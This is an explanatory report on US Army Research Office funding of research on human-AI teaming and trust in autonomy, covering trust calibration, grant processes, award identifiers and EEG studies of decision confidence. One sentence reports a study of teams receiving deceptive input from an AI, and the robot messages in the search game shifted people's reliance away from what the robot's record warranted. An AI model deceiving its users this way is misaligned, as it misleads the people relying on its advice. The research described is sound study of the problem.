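# Army Research Office Funding of Research on Human-AI Teaming and Trust in Autonomy

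## Why the Army pays for research on trust in machines

The Army Research Office (ARO) pays for research outside the US Army's own laboratories, most of it basic research at universities. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army Research Office to launch academic initiative for sensitive, high-impact research* (2026) calls it the Army's "principal extramural basic research agency". ARO has been part of the Army Research Laboratory (ARL), the Army's foundational research laboratory, since 1998. Another ARL directorate focuses on in-house research. ARO's offices are in Research Triangle Park, North Carolina, where more than 100 scientists, engineers and support staff work, according to ARL's *Who We Are*. Some of ARO's money supports studies of how people come to trust autonomous systems, which are machines or programs that choose some of their own actions without step-by-step human instruction.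 Some supports studies of how people make decisions with an AI aid, or work in teams with software agents and robots.

ARO began in June 1951 as the Office of Ordnance Research, at Duke University in Durham, North Carolina. During the Second World War, the Army's arsenals had turned to mass production and left most of their long-range research to universities and private firms. Vannevar Bush, who directed the wartime agency that funded such work, argued afterwards for keeping research separate from production. The new office started 88 projects in its first year. A second office, called the Army Research Office, opened in Arlington, Virginia, in 1958. From 1961, the Durham office managed research in mathematics and the physical sciences, and the Arlington office managed the life sciences, psychology and the social sciences. The Army closed the Arlington office in 1973 and gave its name to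 the Durham office, whose staff moved to Research Triangle Park two years later. The Army was therefore funding outside research on human behaviour decades before the current interest in AI.

Staff at Army laboratories also study trust, so a paper with an Army address may have no connection to ARO. The reliable signs of ARO funding are a paper's acknowledgement, the award record and the recipient's announcement.

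### The Army's case for human-AI teams

In a memo of October 1, 2026, Acting Army Secretary Adam Telle ordered the creation of the Futures and Autonomous Systems Command. He also told the Army's acquisition chief to give priority to fielding several kinds of autonomous system by fiscal 2028, including drones and robots that work alongside crewed vehicles and aircraft, as Scanlon reported in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026). "This goes beyond drones," said Gen. Christopher LaNeve, the acting chief of staff, whom Lawrence quoted in *Three-star will head Army's new autonomy command* (2026). LaNeve formed the new command from an existing one that included ARL's parent organisation, so ARO, which often looks 20 to 30 years ahead, is now under a command whose first deadline is in two years.

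The generals who argue for these machines describe the demand that the research is supposed to meet, though they do not choose ARO's grants. Much of that demand stems from the falling number of soldiers per machine. *Human Autonomy Teaming & the Information for Mixed Squads Laboratory* (Lane and Rexwinkle, 2023), a briefing by two ARL officials on ARL's in-house teaming program, gives the figures. An Abrams tank has a crew of four. For the Next-Generation Combat Vehicle, a family of vehicles that includes robotic ones, Lane and Rexwinkle expected less than one soldier per system, counting drones and software agents as systems. The number of soldiers falls only modestly, from 16 in an older platoon to between 12 and 14 in the new one. The number of machines they have to direct changes more, and Lane and Rexwinkle expected it to keep growing.

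*The Right Way to Get to Human-Machine Integration* (Dooley and Miles, 2025) describes the Army's goal as one soldier controlling many robotic platforms. The first experimental platoon, which the Army set up at Fort Moore, Georgia, after September 2023, was far from that goal. According to *Human-Machine Integration* (Young and Winstead, 2025), its ground section had nine soldiers for three gun-carrying robots, two robot dogs and two small drones, and each armed robot needed one soldier to drive it and another to lead the team and fire the gun. A platoon can have fewer soldiers than machines only if the machines make more choices for themselves, and then it matters what soldiers believe about those choices. The Army plans to field its first regular human-machine platoon in fiscal 2027 to lighten soldiers' cognitive and physical load, according to Shephard Media's *US Army to field first human-machine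 platoon in two years*. At a demonstration day in August 2026, ARL researchers showed technology that lets soldiers direct autonomous air and ground teams, according to *Army Research Lab Demos AI & Soldier-Autonomous Teaming* (Vance, 2026).

The Army also worries about the volume of information its people must process. Soldiers who fly small drones search large areas for long periods by watching the video themselves, and Army engineers want software to pick out likely targets for them, according to the U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (2025). Speaking about computer networks at a conference in August 2026, Lt. Gen. Jeth Rey, the Army's chief information officer, said he wanted AI to move people from processing information by hand to making faster and better-informed decisions. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, said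 at the same event that the Army could not rely on people alone to find and address every weakness in its networks quickly enough. Both remarks appear in Southwest Ledger's *Army leaders discuss human-machine teams, artificial intelligence-enabled agents* (2026).

Eubank's command is also the clearest current case of an Army organisation deciding how far to trust its software. Eubank said in October 2026 that an AI agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months (Ceder, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*, 2026). Ceder gives no error rate for the agent. Humans still supervised all of the work. Staff watch the agents perform routine tasks, and a governance board then decides whether an agent may continue a task unsupervised. To decide well, the board needs a good estimate of how often the agent is right. If the estimate is too high, mistakes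 go unnoticed, and if it is too low, people spend time on unnecessary checks and much of the speed is lost.

The Army also wants machines to take the first risk in battle. Young and Winstead explain its slogan, "No blood for first contact", as using robots to meet the enemy before soldiers do. But the same leaders insist that people keep the gravest decisions. Gen. James Rainey, then head of Army Futures Command, said of ethical decision-making in combat, "We're never going to offload that on a robot", in Army Times' *US Army developing integrated formations of robots and humans* (2023). During trials at Fort Bragg in August 2026, a counter-drone gun turret needed a person's authorisation to act, as Oliverio noted in *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026). Soldiers are expected to answer for machines they do not steer, a demanding job and the one that human-factors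 researchers have worried about longest.

Jessie Chen, an Army scientist who studied soldiers and robots at ARL from 2003, described the problem in late 2020: "The human becomes a supervisor rather than an operator." Chen pointed to accidents with Tesla's Autopilot and Uber's self-driving cars, in which the human supervisors had stopped paying attention and stepped in too late. In 2014, Chen and colleagues had proposed a framework for agent transparency, in which an interface shows the supervisor a machine's intent, reasoning and planned next steps. The Next-Generation Combat Vehicle program adopted an interface design based on this work, according to the U.S. Army's *Dr. Jessie Chen says human factors research can improve how Soldiers interact*. Also in 2020, crews at Fort Carson, Colorado, took a crewed vehicle and armed uncrewed ones through live-fire gunnery while ARL staff measured the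 crews' trust. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes the exercise.

In Chen's accidents, people left too much to a machine. Army writers also fear the opposite failure, that a unit will have robots but not use them properly. Young and Winstead tell commanders that leaders at every level will have to "buy in" to the new formations. In their exercises, soldiers in the lead rifle platoon often opened fire before the robots could draw the enemy's first shots.

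### Trust, reliance and calibration

In this field, trust is a person's expectation that a system will do its task when failure would have bad consequences. Reliance is what the person does with the system's output, such as accepting or overriding it. Trust and reliance do not always match. A gunner with no time to check may accept an answer he doubts. Staff at Army Cyber Command check their agents' work daily because the rules require it, whatever they think of the agents. The riflemen who fired early left the robots unused, but Young and Winstead attributed the problem to tempo, so low trust may have had nothing to do with it.

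Researchers do not always distinguish trust from reliance. *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (Perkins, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette, 2021) quotes an earlier definition by the roboticists Wagner and Arkin, who defined trust as one agent's reliance on others not to act against its well-being. Soldiers use the word even more loosely. The editors of the Modern War Institute's *Modern War Journal* (2026) warn that "autonomy absent accountability erodes trust", meaning the trust on which the military profession depends. In experiments, a questionnaire measures trust while a log of accepted and rejected answers measures reliance, so two papers that both report "trust" may be reporting different things.

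Trust calibration is the match between how reliable a person thinks a system is and how reliable it actually is. The simplest formal version, which Perkins and colleagues take from a 2020 paper by Okamura and Yamada, uses two probabilities. P_auto is the chance that the system will succeed at a task, and P_trust is the user's estimate of that chance.

- Over-trust: P_trust > P_auto
- Under-trust: P_trust < P_auto
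- Calibrated trust: P_trust = P_auto

A user who thinks an aid is right 95% of the time, when the true figure is 80%, over-trusts it by 15 percentage points. Matching users' trust to a system's actual reliability has become an official aim of the Defense Department, which started a Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation in 2023. According to *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, by Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, the Army's share of the center's work is to develop standards for testing and measuring calibrated trust in AI-enabled weapons.

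Both quantities in the definition can change. P_auto depends on the conditions, which an enemy in war works to change. Lane and Rexwinkle treat this as a central difference between military and civilian settings, because hostile action could regularly alter what an autonomous system can do. A crew whose estimate was exactly right in training can trust the system too much a week later, even if its estimate has stayed the same.

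P_trust can also change for reasons that have little to do with performance. Perkins and colleagues had people play an online search-and-rescue game with a robot. Each round, players chose whether to add the robot's finds to the team's score before seeing what the finds were worth. In one version the robot gained points every round. After it displayed a warning that it would not identify targets accurately next time, the number of players who accepted its finds fell from 23 to 13. In another version the robot lost points every round, and an apology with a promise to do better raised the number from 10 to 18. Perkins and colleagues count both shifts as successes because each message moved people in the intended direction. But both messages moved people away from what the robot's record warranted, so they failed as calibration. The results were preliminary and the groups small, and the game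 recorded only whether players accepted or discarded the finds, which is a measure of reliance.

### A worked example

Even perfect calibration does not guarantee good decisions. In a hypothetical case, an aid labels 100 objects in drone video and gets 80 right. A crew member who ignores the aid and studies the picture is right 70% of the time, whether or not the aid is right. Overriding the aid means replacing its label with one's own.

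| What the crew member does | Aid's labels kept | Own labels used | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100, of which 80 right | None | 80 |
| Overrides a random quarter | 75, of which 60 right | 25, of which 17.5 right | 77.5 |
| Overrides half of the aid's errors and nothing else | 90, of which 80 right | 10, of which 7 right | 87 |

In all three rows, the crew member may correctly believe that the aid is right 80% of the time, so P_trust equals P_auto. The results still differ by almost ten calls in a hundred. Random checking does worse than no checking because it mostly replaces the aid's answers with those of a less accurate judge.

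A little algebra shows when overriding pays. Let *f* be the share of the aid's right answers that the crew member overrides, and *h* the share of its wrong answers. Overriding a right answer loses 0.3 of a call on average, since the crew member gets 30% of calls wrong, and there are 80 such answers to lose on. Overriding a wrong answer gains 0.7 of a call, and there are 20 of those. The expected total is therefore

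80 − 24*f* + 14*h*

Someone who overrides at random has *f* equal to *h* and always ends up below 80. To beat plain acceptance, the crew member must override wrong answers at more than about 1.7 times the rate for right ones. This threshold depends on both the crew member's skill and the aid's. A crew member who was right 90% of the time alone would do better to ignore this aid, but no one could tell this from P_trust or P_auto.

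So besides a correct average estimate, the person needs some sign of when the aid has gone wrong on a particular call, in order to tell good advice from bad. Chen's transparent interfaces are meant to give such signs. An explanation that made every answer look equally convincing would lower both *f* and *h* and bring the total back towards 80.

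## How ARO chooses topics and awards money

University researchers who want ARO to fund a study of when people override machines usually apply through a Broad Agency Announcement (BAA), a standing public call for research proposals. The current call, the Army Research Laboratory (ARL)'s *Broad Agency Announcement for Foundational Research* (2022), opened on November 21, 2022 and closes on November 20, 2027. It replaced two separate calls and serves both ARO and the Army Research Directorate, which focuses on ARL's in-house work. On the federal grants website, ARL lists 2,000 expected awards but no total budget. Those awards span every science ARL supports, from polymer chemistry to quantum physics.

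ARL expects the Army to use the results of ARO's grants in 20 to 30 years, and the results of the directorate's awards in 10 to 20. Although ARO may fund applied research (labeled 6.2 in the defense budget), it mostly funds basic research (6.1), which seeks knowledge without a specific product in view. A study of how people rely on a particular decision aid therefore has to produce a finding that will still be useful after the aid is no longer in use.

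### From topic to award

ARL keeps its research topics on a website and can change them without amending its call for proposals. It saves a copy of the list every day so staff can check each proposal against the topics open on the day it arrived. Each topic lists a technical contact, usually the scientist who manages that program, and ARL strongly encourages researchers to speak to this person before writing anything. The topics are suggestions, and a catch-all topic covers ideas that fit nothing else on the list but match one of ARL's broad fields of expertise.

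The researcher may then send an optional white paper, a short outline of the idea. The technical contact reads it and tells the researcher whether ARL encourages a full proposal. ARL accepts proposals at any time while the call is open.

When a full proposal arrives, ARL staff consider its scientific merit, its possible value to the Army and whether there is likely to be money for it. They may stop there if it falls short. Otherwise it goes to expert reviewers inside and outside government. An applicant can restrict the review to government employees, but may then lose the people who know the subject best. For most awards the reviewers use three criteria:

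- the scientific or technical merit of the proposal
- its potential contribution to the Army's mission
- the qualifications and experience of the people who would do the work

The reviewers judge each proposal against these criteria and not against rival proposals, and they recommend either "select" or "do not select".

Staff next check that the costs are reasonable. For grants and cooperative agreements, the Army also assesses the senior researchers for foreign influence. It looks for participation in foreign talent programs, links to people or organisations on US denied lists, funding from a strategic competitor, and ties to that competitor's institutions. It does not consider nationality. The Army can accept the risk, add conditions such as advance notice of foreign travel, ask the applicant for a plan to reduce the risk, or refuse the award. Only a contracting, grants or agreements officer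 can commit the money.

The early conversation with the program manager probably matters more for trust research than for an established field such as fluid dynamics, which has its own topic. Researchers who study trust in autonomy have to show that their work belongs under a topic about social networks, decision tools, brains or robots.

### What the awards are worth

Most of ARO's awards go to single investigators. The others run from a nine-month trial of an idea to a five-year team project.

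| Award | Money | Length | Who can receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single Investigator | No fixed sum. Enough for one investigator and either one or two graduate students or a postdoctoral researcher | 3 years | Open to most kinds of institution |
| Short-Term Innovative Research | Up to $60,000 | 9 months | Open to most kinds of institution |
| Early Career Program | Up to $120,000 a year | 3 years | US citizens, nationals and permanent residents with under five years in a tenure-track post at a US university |
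| Presidential Early Career Award | Up to $200,000 a year | Up to 5 years | Researchers whom ARO's program managers nominate |
| MURI (2021 round) | Typically $1.25 million a year | 3 years, with an option for 2 more | University teams |

A short-term award funds work to find out whether a new concept deserves further research. The money cannot be spent on capital equipment, and the proposal can be no longer than ten pages. An early-career award provides up to $360,000 over three years. Reviewers of early-career proposals also weigh the university's long-term commitment to the researcher, which it can show through salary, time off from administration or support for graduate students. Nobody can apply directly for the presidential award, which is worth up to $1 million. ARO's program managers pick candidates from the proposals and white papers they have already received.

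The largest awards come from the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI), a Defense Department program that dates from 1985. ARO, the Office of Naval Research and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research each run a share of it. Bistreich-Wolfe (2021), writing for ARL about that year's seven new Army teams, put the typical award at $1.25 million a year for three years, with an option for two more:

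- Three years: 3 × $1.25 million = $3.75 million
- Five years: 5 × $1.25 million = $6.25 million

One of ARO's 2021 topics was "Cyber Autonomy through Robust Learning and Effective Human/Bot Teaming". The Department of Defense's *FY2021 Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative* (2021) lists one winner on that topic, a project led by the computer scientist Somesh Jha that studies human-bot cybersecurity teams. A supplementary list of winners, the Department of Defense's *FY2021 Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI)* (2021), adds a second project, AutoCoMBOT, led by Farinaz Koushanfar.

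AutoCoMBOT's award shows that the standard sum was not fully guaranteed. Its team, drawn from three universities, received $2.5 million for 2021 to 2024, and the total would rise to $3.75 million if the project passed a review in its second year, according to UC Santa Barbara (2021). The team could therefore count on only two years of funding at the standard rate. A MURI award reported as $6.25 million reaches that total only if the team passes its review and ARO then funds both option years.

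Grants in the fiscal 2026 round can be larger. In its call, the Department of Defense (2025) allows up to $1.5 million a year for five years, or $7.5 million in total, and estimates about $170 million for the whole round. That would pay for about one full-size grant for each of the call's 22 topics, and a field without a topic is unlikely to get anything. The department may fund several proposals on one topic and none on another.

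ARO's eight topics in the round include fungal networks, metamaterials and magnetism, but none names human-AI teaming. The closest by title is "Ontology Engineering for Machine Learning in Open-ended Sensor, Model, User Systems". Human-machine teaming appears in an Air Force topic on how to build ethical principles into systems that keep learning. The Department of Defense wants new mathematics for this and ways to measure ethical behaviour in teams of people and machines. It excludes bias, fairness and transparency on the grounds that researchers already know these questions. Although the topic belongs to the Air Force office, Gregory Ruark of ARO is one of its three chiefs, so ARO helps choose the work.

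### Where trust appears in ARO's topics

The Army Research Laboratory's *Current Research Topics for the DEVCOM ARL BAA For Foundational Research*, dated December 9, 2024, lists four ARO programs that cover parts of human-AI teaming and trust in autonomy. None is devoted to trust in autonomy, and only one of their descriptions, the one for Social and Cognitive Networks, mentions trust.

The Social and Cognitive Networks program funds research on how the behaviour and thinking of individuals produce effects in teams, organisations and whole populations. Its interests include trust, leadership, team science, cooperation and misinformation. In a separate part of the program, on how groups learn and decide, ARO expresses particular interest in the "social effects of human-agent teaming". This includes how working with software agents affects the way people process information, what biases result,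 and how agents could support several interdependent teams. Proposals must combine social science with rigorous computational methods and study people through their social networks. An experiment with one operator and one decision aid, the most common design in trust research, would have to be broadened to fit. The program also covers topics far from autonomy, including mindfulness and hypnotherapy as ways to build mental resilience.

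The Knowledge Systems program aims to give commanders and soldiers tools that improve their awareness of the battlefield and their decisions. ARO expects that these decision aids will often be software agents. Much of the research it seeks concerns how machines can reason about incomplete networks of information and extract meaning from text and conversation, and how engineers can build AI systems from parts whose behaviour they can specify and monitor. The program's interest in people is in game theory, where ARO wants to understand how human biases affect decisions. ARO suggests that hospitals and other high-stakes users may have been slow to adopt AI partly because it is hard to turn a vague problem into one that an AI system can solve, whereas a trust researcher would more likely begin with what doctors believe about the system.

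The Neurophysiology of Cognition program supports non-medical research on how nervous systems produce thought and performance in animals and people. ARO is especially interested in how processes such as anticipation, complex decision-making and rapid adaptation "translate across teams of human and AI agents". The program also covers how neural systems infer what teammates and adversaries expect. This research could show what happens in a person's brain when a machine partner does something surprising, which is relevant to trust but doesn't measure it directly.

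The fourth program, Advanced Learning-Enabled Intelligent Cyber Physical Systems, covers robots and other machines that must act for long periods in unfamiliar places. ARO wants research on ad hoc teamwork, in which people and machines come together for one problem and then separate. The members have not agreed beforehand on who does what or what information to share, and the machines may have learned in different ways or for different rewards. Each member has to work out what the others can do, and the machines' actions have to make sense to their teammates. The second requirement resembles the transparency that Chen and colleagues proposed for interfaces.

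ARO also wants this program to explore implicit interaction, in which a robot draws information from human actions that aren't directed at it. For instance, a soldier who steps around a robot may be reacting to something the robot has missed. ARO notes that researchers have studied explicit commands and responses far more.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, likewise found that descriptions of AI research across the US military seldom mention trust. ARO's list suggests one reason. Words such as "trusted" and "trustworthiness" appear in a separate program, Information Assurance, where they mostly describe properties that engineers would build into networks and machines, such as resistance to attack and recovery from it. Such research raises a system's actual reliability (P_auto) but leaves open whether users' estimate of that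 reliability (P_trust) will rise with it.

### Budget cuts and reorganisation

The Pentagon cut social science research in 2025. Of the four programs, Social and Cognitive Networks looks the most vulnerable to those cuts because it draws on sociology, psychology and communication. The December 2024 list includes the program but predates the cuts, so it is not evidence that the program's budget survived. That list was still the newest on the federal grants website in July 2026, although the Army Research Laboratory (ARL) had added a notice about quantum research in June. ARL can change topics on its own website without amending the call, so any of the four programs may have changed since the list was published.

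The Army has also moved ARL twice in 2026. Futures and Concepts Command began work in February and became ARL's parent. DVIDS's *U.S. Army Futures and Concepts Command activated under T2COM* describes that command as part of the larger Transformation and Training Command. The Army moved ARL again in October, when it created the autonomy command.

Kimberly Ploskonka became ARL's acting director in June. Ploskonka told staff, "We must increase our speed, agility and innovation," and promised to align the laboratory's research with the Army's wider reorganisation. The Army Research Laboratory (2026) mentioned no change to ARO's programs when it announced the appointment. The Army has reason to want more speed. Manning told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the Army had long struggled to get promising laboratory research into formal acquisition programs.

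ARL still organises its work around eleven fields of expertise, according to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army research helps advance industry-developed hybrid microgrid during exercise in the Philippines*, the same number as in the December 2024 list. That list included Humans in Complex Systems, the field that contains both Social and Cognitive Networks and Neurophysiology of Cognition. The unchanged number is a small sign of continuity, but it is weak evidence about funding because ARL could shrink a program without removing its field.

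### ARL's own research on teams

The Army Research Laboratory (ARL) addresses human-AI teaming more directly in its own programs than ARO does in its topic list. Lane and Rexwinkle described one in-house program, Human Autonomy Teaming, in their 2023 briefing. ARL's *Training AI Teammates Using Human Input* describes another in-house project, which uses people's behaviour, eye movements and electrical signals from the body to train AI models. Its researchers also want to learn how the AI agent changes people's behaviour. The project belongs to the Army Research Directorate, and an ARL scientist advises it.

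ARL also works with outside researchers through cooperative programs, which can be mistaken for ARO's grants because universities do much of the work. One is STRONG (Strengthening Teamwork for Robust Operations in Novel Groups). In its late 2024 call for the program's seventh cycle, the Army Research Laboratory (2024) called both scientists' understanding of human-agent teaming and the evidence for it "nascent". The laboratory wanted universities, companies and government researchers to work on the subject together.

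ArtIAMAS, an agreement between ARL and the University of Maryland, has more practical aims. The university's *Human-Machine Teaming and Understanding* describes a project to test how well people and machines work together. Its researchers want to develop an algorithm that quickly shows a person what an autonomous agent is doing and plans to do next, so that the person can redirect it when necessary. They also plan displays that help people understand uncertain information quickly. Few of ARO's own topics address so directly how a person can know when to override a machine.

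Another ARL program, covered in Intelligence Community News' *ARL posts CJF CRA solicitation*, looks at how analysts form judgments when they work with information agents, including agents built on large language models. ARL is concerned that such teams may develop new biases, which could make people's judgments less reliable.

In May 2019, a panel of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed ARL's human-sciences work at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. The projects it reviewed included interactions within human-autonomy teams, how people understand autonomy, how autonomous systems understand people, and STRONG, so human-autonomy teaming was already a main part of ARL's human-sciences work. The panel did not assess ARO's grants, so its findings do not show whether ARO chose its university projects well.

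The Army Research Institute, another Army agency with a similar name, also funds outside research in this area. It is the Army's lead agency for behavioural and social research on personnel, organisations and the development of soldiers and leaders. It issues its own call and funds both basic and applied research, so an "Army-funded" study of soldiers and machines was not necessarily funded by ARO.

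### Why an award number does not identify the funder

Papers on human-AI teaming often acknowledge an award whose number begins with W911NF. The prefix identifies a division of Army Contracting Command that handles calls and awards for several bodies, so it does not by itself show that ARO funded the work. Readers may assume it does, partly because the contracting office and ARO are both in Research Triangle Park.

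| Call number | Body or program behind the call |
|---|---|
| W911NF-23-S-0001 | ARO and the Army Research Directorate |
| W911NF25S0004 | ARO's part of the fiscal 2026 MURI round |
| W911NF-22-S-0011 | TBAM, an ARL collaborative program |
| W911NF24S0009 | ARL and the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering |

The last call in the table is the Department of Defense's *Research and Education Program for Historically Black Colleges and Universities* (2025), which the contracting office issued for both ARL and the Pentagon's research leadership. The TBAM number comes from a notice by the Army Research Laboratory (2024). Even under the main BAA, a proposal can win money from either ARO or the in-house directorate.

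*Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST)*, the call for a Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) program, invited research on machines with enough social intelligence to work in teams. Its subject could easily be mistaken for an ARO topic, but DARPA issued the call under its own number, HR001119S0034, and ran the competition itself. DARPA expected to make four to six awards in one technical area, many smaller awards in a second and a single award in a third. Defense agencies sometimes have another service's contracting office handle their awards, so a W911NF number on an ASIST paper would not show that ARO had chosen the project or paid for it.

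## Studies of people deciding with an AI aid

People who work with a machine's advice have to judge how likely the machine and they themselves are to be right. In February 2019, a US-UK team began a project to estimate people's confidence in their decisions from brain activity and use those estimates when combining human and machine judgments. Maryam Shanechi, an electrical engineer at the University of Southern California, led the American side, and Riccardo Poli of the University of Essex led the British side. The American team could receive up to $3 million over three years and the British team up to £1.5 million, according to HSToday's *DoD Announces BARI Award for US-UK Collaboration on Human-Machine Teaming*.

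The money came through the Bilateral Academic Research Initiative (BARI), a pilot program for high-risk basic research. The Pentagon's Basic Research Office and the UK Ministry of Defence sponsored the program. Specialists from ARO, the Air Force and Navy research offices and Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) were to manage the project together. In a later paper, *Post-stimulus encoding of decision confidence in EEG*, Sadras (2023) acknowledges funding from ARO itself under contract W911NF1810434 and names BARI as the program. Sadras also credits an ARO contract under an earlier MURI award for research on brain-computer interfaces. Paul (2019), in *Meeting Held at USC Viterbi on International MURI and BARI Initiatives*, reported that Shanechi led that project too, with $11.25 million in funding.

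UMass Medical School's *BARI* describes a plan for virtual humans that would join a group as equal members, along with assistants for individuals and for the whole team. Each individual's assistant would estimate how likely each of that person's decisions was to be correct. Paul adds that the brain-computer interfaces would decode how far people trusted the AI and their human teammates. According to the University of Essex's *Adaptive joint cognitive systems*, the project was meant to produce a prototype for strategic decisions such as allocating resources in an emergency. The experiments described below used much simpler tasks, in which people looked briefly at a picture or video and chose between two answers.

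### Estimating a person's confidence

Asking people how confident they are takes a few seconds that a sentry may not have, and people often misjudge their own accuracy. Confidence can be estimated sooner from response time, since people usually answer faster when they are surer, or from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp.

*Anytime collaborative brain–computer interfaces for enhancing perceptual group decision-making* (Bhattacharyya, Valeriani and colleagues, 2021) tested both signals in two simulated military tasks, with ten people in each. Participants in both tasks had to say whether a figure wore a helmet or a cap. In the first, they saw what a soldier would see while walking down a dark corridor, and the figure appeared in a doorway for a quarter of a second. In the second, the figure walked towards an outpost at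 night, and participants earned more for answering quickly and correctly. Participants were right about 80% of the time in the corridor and 86% at the outpost.

In the corridor task, brain activity differed between right and wrong answers for about half a second before the click. The researchers trained a program to distinguish past decisions labelled right from those labelled wrong. For each new decision, the program estimated the probability that the person was right, and this estimate became the weight of that person's vote. In both tasks, for groups of two to eight, votes weighted by EEG, response time and reported confidence together were more accurate than a simple majority.

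The method can also give a group's answer before everyone has voted. The program updated the answer every tenth of a second as votes and confidence reports came in. Accuracy rose and then levelled off, often before the last person had replied. Simple majority voting sometimes became less accurate as more votes came in, because the fastest people were often the most accurate and the late votes diluted theirs.

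It is less clear how much the EEG itself adds, because response time alone also beat a simple majority. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest using response time where people can't wear electrodes, though it is slightly less accurate. They expect hard exercise, strong acceleration or severe mental fatigue to make their EEG method unusable. Soldiers experience all three, so a drone operator in a quiet room is a more likely user than an infantry squad.

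This experiment had no AI member, and ARO's part in it is uncertain. The University of Essex lists it among the BARI project's publications, but Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe BARI as an extension of the work to harder problems. *Collaborative Brain-Computer Interfaces to Enhance Group Decisions in an Outpost Surveillance Task*, by Bhattacharyya, Valeriani and colleagues, links the outpost task to both MURI and BARI in its funding note, which also lists British funders.

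### Giving a machine a vote

The ARO contract number appears in the acknowledgement of *Cyborg groups enhance face recognition in crowded environments* (Valeriani and Poli, 2019). In the experiment, ten people searched crowd scenes for a face they had memorised. Each of the 288 images stayed on the screen for 300 milliseconds, and a quarter of them contained the target. A face-recognition network judged the same images.

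| | All images judged correctly | Targets found | Target-free images judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average participant | 72.3% | 56.9% | 77.4% |
| Network | 84.4% | 41.7% | 98.6% |
| Answering "absent" every time | 75% | 0% | 100% |

Overall accuracy means little when most images contain no target, as the simple arithmetic in the last row shows. The average participant had lower overall accuracy than a rule that always answers "no target". The network had the highest overall accuracy but missed more than half of the targets. When Valeriani and Poli tuned it with a measure that gave more weight to finding targets, it found 48.6% of them and its overall accuracy fell to 82.6%.

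To combine the votes, they counted "absent" as +1 and "present" as −1, multiplied each vote by a weight and added up the results:

score = (sum of each person's weight × vote) + (network's weight × vote)

A positive score meant "absent" and a negative one "present". Each person's weight was the probability that they were right, as estimated from EEG. The network's weight depended on the measured difference between the target's face and the most similar face in the image. A difference below about 0.53 counted as a match. The weight was zero at this threshold and rose towards one as the difference moved further above or below it. The formula gives "absent" a weight of about 0.09 for a difference of 0.535, and about 0.98 for a difference of 0.750.

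Suppose two people say "absent" with weights of 0.35 and 0.40, and a third says "present" with a weight of 0.90. A simple majority vote would give "absent", but the weighted score is 0.75 − 0.90 = −0.15, so the answer is "present". Adding a hesitant "absent" from the network raises the score to −0.06, which leaves the answer as "present", while a firm "absent" raises it to 0.83 and changes the answer to "absent".

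Giving the network a vote with the same weight as everyone else's raised the accuracy of pairs by more than 10%, largely because it broke ties. The gain was only 2–3% for the largest groups. Groups of three to nine did best with both the network and the confidence weights. But the weights could not correct a group's decision when nearly everyone had missed the target, and more than half of the participants missed the target in 39% of the images that contained one.

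The confidence estimates were informative but rough. The median weight was 0.850 when a person was right and 0.747 when the person was wrong. For the network, the medians were 0.834 and 0.793, a difference that could be due to chance. Valeriani and Poli thought a person would usually outweigh the network when the two disagreed, and that this might make people more willing to work with it. Their medians suggest the two were more evenly matched, since a typical right answer from either outweighs a typical wrong answer from the other.

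No participant saw the network's answers, so the experiment did not test whether people accept or override a machine. Each participant worked alone, and the researchers assembled the groups afterwards on a computer. They formed every possible group from the same ten people, which gives 252 groups of five. Those groups overlap heavily, so the very small p-values in the paper overstate the strength of the evidence. ARO probably paid for little of the data collection, because the experiment received ethical approval in 2014 and had produced a paper in 2017, before BARI began.

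People who see an AI's answer can be misled by it, and their response times might then no longer indicate their accuracy. Nijjar, Poli and colleagues (2025) studied teams that received deceptive input from an AI, and argue that confidence estimated from EEG remained reliable where behavioural cues failed. One co-author works at Dstl. The Essex group has received British defence funding throughout, so ARO did not necessarily fund its later papers.

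### Detecting doubt before the decision

An aid meant to stop a bad decision needs its estimate before the person answers, unlike a vote weight, which can be calculated afterward. Sadras tested whether EEG could supply an estimate in time. Sixteen people saw a figure in a cap or a helmet, blurred to one of five levels, for 250 milliseconds, and rated their confidence after answering. Some answered at once, while others had to wait 1.75 seconds so that brain activity from seeing the picture would not mix with activity from preparing to click.

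Without the wait, confident and unconfident trials differed both about half a second after the picture appeared and around the time of the click. With the wait, they differed after the picture appeared but not around the time of the click. Sadras concludes that the brain's signal of confidence is tied to seeing and judging the picture, and that earlier studies may have linked it to the response because judging and responding overlapped in time. The signal therefore comes early enough for an aid to act on it.

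Sadras then compared six programs for identifying the most confident fifth of the trials using only brain activity from before the answer. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, did best, probably because it needs less training data than the neural networks. It scored 0.75, meaning that it rated a randomly chosen confident trial above a randomly chosen unconfident one about three times in four. Guessing would score 0.5.

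A computer simulation tested whether that would be good enough to help. When the simulated user seemed unsure, the system showed the picture again, and it accepted an answer only once the user seemed confident. A comparison system repeated pictures at random, but each showing took 450 milliseconds instead of 700. The score was

(right answers − *k* × wrong answers) ÷ total time

where *k* is the cost of a mistake. Suppose a user makes 100 decisions in 100 seconds and gets 80 right, but with the aid takes 150 seconds and gets 90 right. If mistakes cost nothing extra (*k* = 0), the user does better without the aid, by 0.80 to 0.60. If each mistake cancels three right answers (*k* = 3), the aid wins by 0.40 to 0.20. The simulation followed the same pattern over 100,000 trials at each setting. The aid helped when the task was hard and mistakes were expensive, and it was a waste of time when the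 task was easy and mistakes were cheap.

No real user tried the system. The simulation also assumes that every repeat raises the user's confidence and that accuracy rises with it. But a second look at a misleading picture could make someone surer of the wrong answer. Sadras suggests that a future system could offer an AI's opinion when it detects doubt, which would make the decoder part of an AI aid. The risk of making someone surer of a wrong answer would be greater there, because unsure people may be the most likely to accept bad advice.

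### Intelligence analysts and chatbots

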